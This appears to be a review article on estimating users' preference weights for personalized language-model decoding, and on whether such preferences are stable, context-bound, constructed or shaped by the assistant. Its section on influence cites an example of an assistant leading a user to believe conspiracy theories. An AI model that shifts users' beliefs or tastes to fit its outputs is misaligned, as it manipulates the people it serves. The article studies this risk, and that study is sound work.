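# Stability of inferred user preferences across contexts, tasks and time

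## How an assistant infers what a user wants and steers its output

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of possible tokens with different probabilities. Developers usually train the model toward what people in general seem to like. They pay or recruit many people, called annotators, to judge responses, then adjust the model to produce more of what the annotators favored. Because the judgments are pooled, the result is a compromise that can't suit both people who want three lines without pleasantries and people who want to feel listened to.

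Personalized decoding is an attempt to serve individual users better without training a new model for each one. The developer keeps one fixed base model and estimates, from a modest number of a user's choices, how much that user values qualities such as brevity, formality or warmth. The estimate then shifts the base model's token probabilities as it writes. Much of the appeal is practical, because the estimate is a short list of numbers and serving a different user only requires loading a different list.

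This works only if the list still describes the user when the assistant applies it, which may be on the next prompt, on an unrelated task or half a year later. But people contradict themselves for different reasons, and a simple calculation shows why the reason matters.

### From choices to weights

Call each scored quality of a response an attribute, and write $r_k(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on attribute $k$. Some scores are easy to get. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compute a length score directly from the number of tokens. For vaguer qualities, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, take a small model and compare how probable a response is when the instructions ask for, say, an emotional assistant with how probable it is when they don't. The reward that user $u$ gets from a response is then a weighted sum of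 the scores:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x,y)$$

The numbers $w_k$ are the user's preference weights, and together they form the user's profile. The scores depend on the prompt $x$, but the weights don't depend on the prompt or the date. If a user's weight for brevity is 0.8, it is 0.8 for both a tax question and a eulogy.

Few people could state their weights if asked, so developers infer them from pairwise comparisons, in which the user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The link between choices and weights is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

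$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the chance that the user prefers the first response. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people's choices are therefore somewhat inconsistent, and most inconsistent when the two responses are about equally good.

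Suppose the first response scores 1.0 higher than the second on brevity and 0.5 lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, the difference in reward is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the model predicts that the user picks the first response 67% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.2 on brevity and 0.8 on warmth, the difference is 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the prediction falls to 45%, so the second response is the better one to write.

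Fitting reverses this calculation. Given the attribute scores and a record of choices, the developer uses logistic regression to find the weights that make those choices most probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate a new user's weights this way using 10 to 20 comparisons. One comparison would narrow the weights very little. In the example, any profile that gives brevity more than half the weight of warmth favors the first response, so many different profiles fit a user who picks it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) therefore presents a method that estimates a range of plausible weights for each person, with a measure of the uncertainty in those weights, rather than only a best guess.

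The more consistently a user chooses, the larger the weights. Doubling both, to 1.6 and 0.4, raises the predicted chance of picking the first response from 67% to 80%, although the balance between brevity and warmth stays the same. The regression will therefore give small weights to anyone whose choices look erratic, whatever the cause. A user who wants brevity at work and warmth at home, with the two sets of weights above, would pick the first response about 56% of the time if half the comparisons came from each setting. Equal weights of 0.5 predict almost exactly that figure, but they don't describe the user in either setting.

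People who build these systems already know this. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert lists the conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences and concludes that essentially none hold, because preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on context and framing. Developers still use this single-number model because it is easy to fit and often predicts well enough.

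### From weights to text

Once there is a profile, the decoder has to act on it. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model, left alone, would produce response $y$. The steering rule multiplies this probability by a factor that grows with the user's reward:

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} e^{r_u(x,y')/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)}$$

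The denominator is the sum of the multiplied values over all possible responses $y'$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) justifies the rule as the exact solution to maximizing expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the base model. The text stays close to what the base model would have written for anybody when $\beta$ is large, and is mostly determined by the profile when $\beta$ is small.

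If the base model is equally likely to write either of the two earlier responses, then at $\beta = 1$ the steered model, choosing between them, writes the first 67% of the time for the user who values brevity and 45% of the time for the user who values warmth. These figures match the earlier ones because the formulas coincide. At $\beta = 0.25$, they become 94% and 31%. Strong steering turns a mild tendency into something close to a fixed habit, and it also amplifies any mistake in the weights.

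No decoder can apply the rule as written, because there are far too many possible responses to list. It has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. The exact probability of a token would be its base probability times the average of $\exp(r_u/\beta)$ over all the ways the base model might continue from there, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. For example, the opening words "No" and "First" are both short, but "First" tends to introduce a list, which makes the response longer than a user who values brevity would want. An appendix to *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that combining scores at the current token alone gives the right probabilities only in special cases, such as when every candidate token leads to equally good continuations on average.

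Every practical method is therefore an approximation. In the crudest, the base model writes several complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, without steering individual tokens. Mudgal and colleagues train a second model to predict, from an unfinished response, the average reward of its possible completions, and they use that prediction to raise or lower the probability of each next token. Drift runs a small model with and without each attribute instruction, then adds a weighted sum of the differences in token scores to the base model's token scores. Other methods train a small model for each attribute to supply token-level rewards.

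Each of these approaches has drawbacks. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *UniARM* that a reward model trained on complete responses judges fragments poorly, that completing every candidate to score it is slow, and that separately trained attribute models can steer the output in conflicting directions when a decoder combines them. Better engineering can reduce these problems, but it can't correct wrong preference weights. If a user's preferences have changed since last year, even a perfect decoder using last year's profile would steer toward a response the user no longer wants.

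### Four reasons why a person's judgments disagree

Suppose that in March a user asks for help declining an invitation. The assistant shows two drafts whose scores differ by the amounts in the example, and the user picks the brief one. In June the user asks for help answering a neighbor's complaint, sees two drafts with the same score differences, and picks the warm one. The assistant has been writing in a warm style all spring.

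The June choice may just be random error. In that case the weights stayed at 0.8 and 0.2, and the choice is one of the 33% that go the other way under the Bradley-Terry model. Another possibility is context shift, a difference in what the same person prefers from one topic, task or situation to another. The user would then like brevity in refusals and warmth in disputes, and would have done so in March too. The cause may also be drift, a change over time in what a person prefers in the same situation, in which case the user would have wanted a warm refusal by June as well. Finally, the assistant may have influenced the user, with months of warm replies creating a taste for them that the user would not otherwise have acquired.

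The two choices are consistent with all four accounts. With fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the chance of picking the brief draft and then the warm one is 0.67 × 0.33, or about 22%. If the weights had swapped by June, the chance is 0.67 × 0.55, or about 37%. That favors a change in the weights over random error, but by less than two to one. The choices can't distinguish between context shift, drift and influence, because all three accounts assume the same weights for each choice and differ only on what caused the change.

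Published examples can have the same gap. Yu and colleagues describe an annotator who preferred numbered steps in a reply about cooking lasagne but flowing prose in a reply about last-minute cramming, and they interpret this as context shift. Their interpretation seems plausible, but one choice on each topic can't rule out random error. The rejected lasagne reply also contained no recipe, so the annotator may have chosen the other reply because it was more useful, not because of its layout.

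A natural way to measure random error is to show the user the same prompt and the same two responses again after a short interval, with the earlier choice hidden. This keeps topic and content constant and leaves little time for anything else to change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a check, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same response 68.0% of the time. That rate is compatible with no change in anybody's preferences, because a person with perfectly stable weights who picks one response of each pair with probability 0.8 would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

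Repeating choices after several different intervals, rather than just one, can show whether inconsistency comes from noise or from changing values. If errors are independent and the weights are fixed, agreement should be the same after ten minutes as after ten weeks. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) looked at 30 people who each made 210 choices between snacks, with 60 pairs appearing twice. The more choices lay between the two appearances of a pair, the less often people chose the same snack again. At least for snacks, then, some of what looks like noise is change in the underlying values within a single session. This calls into question a common simplification in true-and-error models, which Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) apply to repeated gambles in *Testing the Generalizability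 of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*. These models treat a choice as either the person's true preference or a slip, and they normally assume that the true preference stays the same between close repeats.

Measuring people repeatedly over longer periods makes it possible to separate the sources of variation in their answers more finely. In research on willingness to take risks, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* fits a model that separates random error, the share of variation that is open to change, and the speed of that change. Its estimate of reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averages 0.61 when people describe their own tendencies and 0.25 when researchers infer them from behavior in tasks. Preferences about prose may behave differently from preferences about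 risk, but a profile inferred from pairwise comparisons looks more like a behavioral measure than a self-description, so it would be unwise to assume that it is much less noisy.

To check for context shift, a developer needs to observe the user's preferences on both topics on both dates. If the user wants brief refusals and warm replies to complaints in March and again in June, the topic explains the disagreement. If both preferences moved toward warmth between March and June, time explains it, and the developer still has to find out whether the assistant contributed to the change. A developer who asks each user only new questions, chosen to be as informative as possible about the weights, will have few of the repeats that any of these checks need.

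Influence is the hardest to establish. A preference has been influenced if it would have been different had the person not used the assistant, and no record of one user's choices, however long, can show what that user would otherwise have preferred. Establishing influence requires a comparison with similar people who did not use the assistant, or who used a version with a different style, preferably assigned at random. Comparing the same people before and after can show a change that never happened. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a 2013 review, simulates people who rate some items, choose between items they rated equally, and then rate them again. Their true preferences stay fixed, yet the chosen items appear to gain on the rejected ones. This happens because the first ratings are noisy, and the choice partly reveals which item the person already preferred.

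Even a clean experiment would leave open what an assistant should do about the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if the assistant had already led him to believe them. Weights fitted to Bob's comparisons will accurately describe his preferences at the time he makes them, whether that is before or after the assistant has changed his beliefs.

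A disagreement about what the weights describe underlies these questions of measurement. They may describe a lasting profile, a preference constructed when someone asks the question, a preference tied to a context, or a preference that the assistant helped to form. If the profile is lasting, the user had weights before the two responses appeared, those weights hold across tasks, and the user would have them without the assistant. The construction view conflicts with the first claim, the context-bound view with the second, and the influence view with the third. The construction and context-bound views also differ on whether a person in the same situation will prefer the same things when the question is reworded or the alternatives change. The construction and influence views differ on whether a warm draft from the assistant sways only the user's immediate answer or changes what the user wants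 next month. The context-bound and influence views differ on whether the assistant's earlier responses affect what a user prefers while the context stays the same.

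## The view that each user has one lasting profile

A developer who estimates a user's weights once and then reuses them assumes that the weights will also fit prompts the user hasn't written yet. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that a user's preferences are relatively stable across interactions and don't depend on the next prompt. They accept that preferences evolve, but argue that in many applications, such as education and dialogue, preferences stay consistent for as long as the developer needs.

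Much of the case for a lasting profile is that it saves computation. In POPI, one language model turns what the developer knows about a user, such as a few past choices, into a short plain-English summary of that user's preferences. A second model then receives the summary with every new prompt. On ELIX, a benchmark of scientific explanations for readers at five levels of education, the raw record runs to about 3,175 tokens and the summary to about 53, so reusing the summary for a thousand prompts saves about three million input tokens. Because the summary is ordinary text, the developer can also give it to another company's model without retraining anything.

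Chen and colleagues also tried writing a new summary for each prompt, but this improved the responses too little to justify the extra work. This result is weaker support for stability than it seems, because the users in ELIX are personas, such as a child, and GPT-4o judges how well each response suits the persona. Simple language suits a child whatever the question, so a prompt-specific summary could add little.

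### Stable tastes in economics

Economists have defended similar assumptions for decades. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They said that nobody could prove this working hypothesis directly, and that readers should judge it by the explanations it produced.

Stigler and Becker give the example of a person who listens to good music and comes to want more of it. They explain this without assuming that the person's tastes have changed. In their account, people want music appreciation, which takes both listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each further hour yields more appreciation than the last. The person consumes more appreciation because it now takes less time to produce.

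The same reasoning applies to someone who is learning to program and asks an assistant for long explanations in March but only code in June. This user may have wanted to understand the answer as quickly as possible all along, and has become faster at reading code. Even if that taste stayed the same, a weight on brevity that a developer stored in March would be out of date by June. Stigler and Becker's other claim, that tastes hardly differ between people, also fits poorly with personalization.

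The discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is closer to what developers need. It holds that people have coherent preferences, but that their choices reveal them poorly when the task is unfamiliar and come to match them with practice and good enough incentives. If this is true of people who compare AI responses, a user's earliest comparisons are the least trustworthy, and a developer should give them less weight or treat them as practice. Methods that build a profile from a user's first 10 or 20 comparisons and count them all equally make neither adjustment.

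### Estimating weights from a fixed list of attributes

The method Drift can build a profile with little computation. Kim and colleagues start from 41 attributes, each corresponding to a word or two added to an instruction. To score a response on an attribute, they divide the probability that a small model gives the response with the added words by the probability without them, then take the logarithm.

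For every comparison, the developer subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, attribute by attribute, and then adds up these differences over all the comparisons. If $d_k$ is the total for attribute $k$, the user's weight on it is

$$w_k = \frac{d_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}}$$

The denominator rescales the weights so that their squares sum to one. Suppose a user makes three choices, and the chosen responses beat the rejected ones on brevity by 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3, and on warmth by −0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The totals are 1.8 for brevity and 0.6 for warmth, so the weights are 0.95 and 0.32. The third choice went against brevity, but it only lowered the brevity total from 2.1 to 1.8.

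To generate text, Kim and colleagues keep the seven attributes with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. The adjusted score of each candidate token is then:

$$h_u(t) = h_{\text{base}}(t) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_k w_k \big( h_k(t) - h_0(t) \big)$$

Here $t$ is a candidate token, $h_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's score, $h_k$ is the small model's score with attribute $k$ in the instruction, and $h_0$ is the small model's score without it. Suppose the base model is equally likely to open a refusal with "No" or "Thanks". The brevity instruction raises the score of "No" relative to "Thanks" by 1.0, and the warmth instruction lowers it by 1.0. For the user above, at $\beta = 1$, the net change is 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63, and the chance of "No" rises from 50% to 65%.

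The resulting profile is easy to read. For example, one person who used language models only to learn a language had a large positive total for "concise" and a large negative total for "old-fashioned", which makes sense for a learner.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the weights always have the same overall length, so the method steers a user who answers at random as strongly as one who answers with perfect consistency. The logistic regression in the previous section would have given the erratic user small weights, but Kim and colleagues avoided it because they found it unstable with only a few comparisons.

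The sum also doesn't account for when each comparison was made. Kim and colleagues note that personal preferences can change quickly, and that a developer can update the profile by adding new comparisons. But the old comparisons stay in the total. If a user made 100 choices in favor of brevity and then their taste reversed, they would need to make about 100 equally clear choices against it to bring the weight back to zero.

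### Learning the attributes from other people's choices

A fixed list of attributes can miss what a user cares about. Three groups arrived at much the same solution at about the same time: learn the attributes from the choices of many people. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call theirs low-rank reward modeling in *LoRe*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the term reward features in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

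All three start with comparisons labeled with the person who made them. These can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, with a 1 wherever the person picked the first response. If a handful of attributes explain most of the choices, this table can be approximately reproduced from two much smaller ones, one with each person's weights on the attributes and the other with the attribute differences for each pair. PReF starts with a standard factorization of this kind, then adjusts both tables to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. For a new user, the developer keeps the attributes fixed and fits only that user's weights.

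The groups differ in how they compute the attributes. LoRe learns a few weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a response, and requires each user's weights on those sums to be non-negative and add up to one. Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of a language model with several outputs, one per attribute, and train the network on comparisons from many raters. They also tried fitting individual weights to features from a model that had never distinguished between raters, but this predicted new users' choices no better than a single reward model for everybody. The attributes themselves therefore seem to require training data in which people disagree and each comparison is linked to its rater.

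PReF also selects which comparisons to show the user. After each answer, it finds the combination of weights with the most uncertain estimate and generates two responses that differ mainly along that combination. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### Who made the choices

Many of the reported gains come from simulated users, though the gains look good. Several of the tests use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged responses during live conversations with language models. The win rates in the table compare personalized responses with responses that were not personalized.

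| Method | Comparisons per new user | Who made the choices | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPI, Chen and colleagues | 4 | Simulated personas | Win rates of 64% on explanations and 81% on reviews, with the writing model unchanged |
| Drift, Kim and colleagues | 100 | GPT-4 playing personas | Win rates of 61% to 63% |
| Drift, Kim and colleagues | 40 | Six PRISM participants | Better predictions than ordinary reward models, which were near chance |
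| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 5 to 10 | Language models standing in for PRISM participants | Win rates of 77% to 80% |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 15 | 28 volunteers | Win rate of 67% |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 9 | Random mixtures of ten reward models | 93% to 96% of choices predicted, against 86% to 93% for one shared reward model |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 50 | 20 annotators of Reddit summaries | 66% to 67% predicted, against 60% to 64% |
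| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | About 4 | 643 PRISM participants | 71% predicted, against 61% |
| Reward features, Barreto and colleagues | 10 | Artificial raters defined by a formula | About 70% predicted; GPT-4o, given the same ten choices, was near chance |

The LoRe figures deserve less weight because *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found a formatting error in LoRe's released code. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

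The larger problem is that simulated users have lasting profiles by construction. Each of Barreto and colleagues' artificial raters likes or dislikes 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always picks the response with the higher total. Their preferences are consistent and never change. Success with these raters shows that the method can recover a lasting profile where one exists, but not that people have one. Kim and colleagues found that cutting the number of attributes reduced accuracy slightly more for real PRISM participants than for simulated personas, and they took this to mean that real preferences are more complex.

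People are harder to test because the same person has to come back to judge the new responses. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by running the whole test in one sitting. Each of their 28 volunteers compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was adjusted to those weights, but the volunteers didn't know that anything had changed. They chose the adjusted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The attributes came entirely from simulated users, so it's somewhat surprising that they worked so well for people.

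This is probably the best evidence in the table for reusing a profile, because the weights carried over from one set of prompts to another and real people preferred the result. But a single sitting can't show whether the weights would still work a month later. Volunteers also never saw responses adjusted to someone else's weights. If most volunteers shared a preference that GPT-4o's default responses don't meet, the same adjustment for everyone might have won nearly as often.

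### How error shrinks with more comparisons

Proponents of a lasting profile can also argue from statistics. If a user's weights are fixed and each choice contains some random error, observing enough choices will bring the estimate arbitrarily close to the true weights.

Take a user whose true weight on brevity is 0.7, and pairs in which one response scores one point higher on brevity and the two are otherwise equal. The user picks the briefer response with probability $p = \sigma(0.7)$, or 67%. The formula with which PReF measures its uncertainty then reduces, if one leaves out the penalty on large weights, to a simple standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true weight) after $n$ comparisons:

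$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \, p(1-p)}}$$

After 20 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.47 and the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.7 runs from −0.2 to 1.6, so the developer can't yet rule out that the user mildly dislikes brevity. After 200 comparisons, ten times as many, the standard error is still about a third as large, at 0.15, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0.

Better questions help too. If the responses differ by two points on brevity instead of one, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.28, which would otherwise take 57 comparisons. This is partly why PReF can work with 15. But a real profile has several weights, and all of them have to be estimated from the same few choices. With 40 comparisons per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from going beyond six attributes.

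The same arithmetic gives what may be the most persuasive argument for a single profile, because it works even if the profile isn't quite real. Suppose that the user's weight on brevity differs between work and home, and that the developer has 10 comparisons from each. Two separate estimates would each have a standard error of about 0.67. Pooling all 20 comparisons reduces this to 0.47, but the result estimates the average of the two weights, which differs from both. Pooling still gives the smaller total error unless the two weights differ by more than about 0.95, which exceeds the user's whole weight of 0.7. With 200 comparisons in total, the threshold falls to about 0.3. So a developer with little data may be right to assume one profile for a user who has two, but the assumption becomes harder to defend as data accumulates.

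All of this depends on the errors being independent, so that a choice that errs toward brevity is no more likely to come with others that do. An error that all the comparisons share doesn't average out. If the user makes every comparison on a phone while commuting, and this adds 0.5 to the apparent weight on brevity, the estimate will settle around 1.2 instead of 0.7. After 20 comparisons, the interval around 1.2 is wide enough to include 0.7. After 200, it runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 and excludes the correct value, so the extra data has made the developer more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

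Barreto and colleagues prove a related result about training. They bound the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population, where $m$ raters judge $n$ examples each. The bound depends on the variance of the average error, which is

$$\frac{1}{m} \left( \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}} \right)$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the error varies across examples from the same rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average error varies across raters. More examples per rater shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, so reducing the $V_{\text{between}}$ term requires more raters. For a fixed number of examples, the bound is tightest when every example comes from a newly sampled rater.

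The formula also applies to one user who makes comparisons in several sittings, with sittings replacing raters. Suppose the user's apparent weight on brevity shifts between sittings with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because of mood or the device. Then 200 comparisons in one sitting give a total error of about 0.52, while 20 comparisons spread over ten sittings give about 0.50. Anyone who wants a lasting profile is therefore better off asking two questions on each of ten days than 200 on the day the user signs up. An onboarding questionnaire is the natural way to infer preferences once and reuse them, but it is close to the worst design for measuring lasting preferences.

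### Why contradictions don't refute the view

People can have lasting profiles and still contradict themselves. In a random-utility model, a person compares responses by adding to each one's reward a random term that takes a new value at every choice. The random term covers passing influences, such as a lapse of attention or a phrase that happens to annoy the person. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. Shenfeld and colleagues accordingly treat each choice as random, with the user's weights determining only the probability of choosing each response.

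This allows a lot of contradiction. The user with a weight of 0.7 picks the briefer response 67% of the time, so two answers to the same pair will disagree 44% of the time (2 × 0.67 × 0.33). The weight stays the same throughout, though an observer might well conclude that the user has no settled view about brevity. Plott's hypothesis allows a little less contradiction, since it implies that contradictions should become rarer as the user gains practice.

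Random error can't explain every pattern of answers. With fixed weights and independent random terms, the chance of a reversal depends only on how far apart the two responses are in reward. At a difference of 3, a user asked twice should give different answers only about 9% of the time. A lasting profile with random error doesn't explain a user who reverses nearly half of such choices, or one whose reversals all go toward warmth whenever the subject turns to family.

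## The view that preferences are constructed when people are asked

A developer who fits weights to a user's choices assumes that the user had those weights before seeing the responses. Many psychologists who study decisions doubt this. In their view, someone choosing between a brief draft and a warm one often has no ready answer and forms one from whatever comes to mind, such as the wording of the question or something they read a minute earlier. They call the result a constructed preference. It can be sincere, but a different way of asking would have produced a different answer, so a profile fitted to such answers partly reflects how the questions were asked.

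The evidence comes mostly from research on gambling, public policy and shopping, not from judgments of AI responses. Much of the argument relies on four studies, each of which contradicts a different assumption behind treating preferences as a fixed set of weights.

### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

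Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one, although anyone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it. The opposite reversal, choosing the risky bet but putting a higher price on the safe one, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

This contradicts the assumption that people apply the same weights however they express their preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the possible losses affected only choices and the possible winnings affected only prices. If the same happens with AI responses, scoring each response out of 100 will produce a different profile of a user than pairwise comparisons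 would.

Random error is the obvious alternative explanation, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it. Let $p$ be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that students report the opposite of their true preference with probability $r$ when choosing and $s$ when pricing. The chances of the two kinds of reversal are then

$$P(\text{choose safe, price risky higher}) = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$$

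$$P(\text{choose risky, price safe higher}) = pr(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)s$$

The observed rates were 42.5% and 3.1%. For the model to fit the full set of answers, $p(1-p)$ would have to equal 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, at $p = 0.5$. At that value, which is the closest possible fit, the two formulas give the same result whatever the error rates. Random error alone therefore can't explain why nearly all the reversals went one way.

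Higher stakes didn't remove the effect. Fourteen students played for real money, saw every bet three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. An experimenter then urged 11 students to reconsider and, if necessary, showed them how their answers could lose them their winnings. The experimenter could sell them the risky bet at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back at their own lower price, and repeat. Two students still refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

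### Different words for the same outcome

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group of 155 read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

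If people choose by applying fixed weights to outcomes, describing the same outcomes differently shouldn't change their choices. Each student read only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

Applying this to an assistant takes some care, because the wording of a response is part of what the user is judging. A user who prefers "most patients recover" to "some patients die" may just care about tone. The closer parallel is the wording of the developer's question. A developer who shows a user two drafts wants the same information whether the question is "Which would you keep?" or "Which would you throw away?", but the user might look for merits to answer the first and faults to answer the second.

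Tversky and Kahneman also found that people's separate choices can add up to something they don't want. They gave 150 people two decisions at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together would have given the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined versions, all of them chose the better one. A user might likewise pick the fuller of two answers every time and still dislike a conversation of twenty full answers.

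### Answers from people without an opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse raised the possibility that some people have no preference to measure. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side as they had two years earlier, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

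In the data Converse analysed, people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers as well as those from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have been better predictors. Converse concluded that a minority had completely stable opinions and that nearly everyone else was answering at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. His model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, where fewer than 20% of people seemed to hold a real opinion.

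If a share $c$ of people are perfectly stable and the rest answer at random, with equal chances of either answer, then $c + (1-c)/2$ of people will give the same answer in two interviews. Under this model, agreement of 65% would imply that only 30% of people have an opinion. But agreement would also be 65% if everybody had a real but weak leaning and gave the answer it favors about 77% of the time. Both accounts also predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in all three interviews. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reply based on the same interviews, rejected Converse's conclusion partly because people's answers can vary even when they have an attitude.

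Converse had good evidence against the suggestion that the questions were simply unreliable. He picked out people who had brought up a topic without prompting, and their answers on that topic were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The questions seem to have worked for people who cared about the subject. But this doesn't rule out weak leanings among everyone else.

A developer can more easily tell a weak leaning from no preference, because one user can make dozens of comparisons. After 100 similar choices between formal and informal drafts, a user with no preference will have picked each kind about 50 times, while a user with the weak leaning will have picked one kind about 77 times.

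### Consistent answers with an arbitrary starting point

The experiments so far mostly show inconsistency, but *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that people can also be consistent about preferences with an arbitrary origin. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would pay a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

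Later experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before deciding. In one experiment, students first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents or for 50 cents. Those who had considered 10 cents then asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds. In an auction version, bids within each market moved closer together, but toward that market's starting level.

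Consistent choices are weaker evidence of a lasting profile than they appear. If a user's first few comparisons happen to favor brevity, later choices may follow that precedent, and a test of whether the user repeats them would find consistency even if the user has no lasting preference for brevity.

The starting price changed how much people asked to be paid for listening to the noise, but it had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. Pairwise comparisons may therefore avoid much of the problem, since people only have to judge which of two things is better, not how much either is worth.

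User profiles probably depend on constructed preferences to some extent, because a profile has to say how much of one attribute a user would give up for another. With weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, one point of brevity is worth four points of warmth. Ariely and colleagues tested such trade-offs without money by having people choose between listening to an unpleasant noise and drinking vinegar mixed with Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of noise would accept up to 82 seconds of it, on average, to avoid the drink. Those who had first considered three minutes would accept 162 seconds. Everyone knew that less noise was better, and people accepted more noise to avoid larger drinks, but the amount they would accept for a given drink roughly doubled. Similarly, a user may be sure that shorter responses are better, other things being equal, but have no settled view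 on how much warmth to give up for brevity.

### How people might put an answer together

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, explains constructed preferences by the order in which people ask themselves questions. People who set a price for an object ask themselves, one question at a time, why they should own it and why they shouldn't. They think of more reasons in answer to the first question, partly because those reasons make it harder to think of answers to the second.

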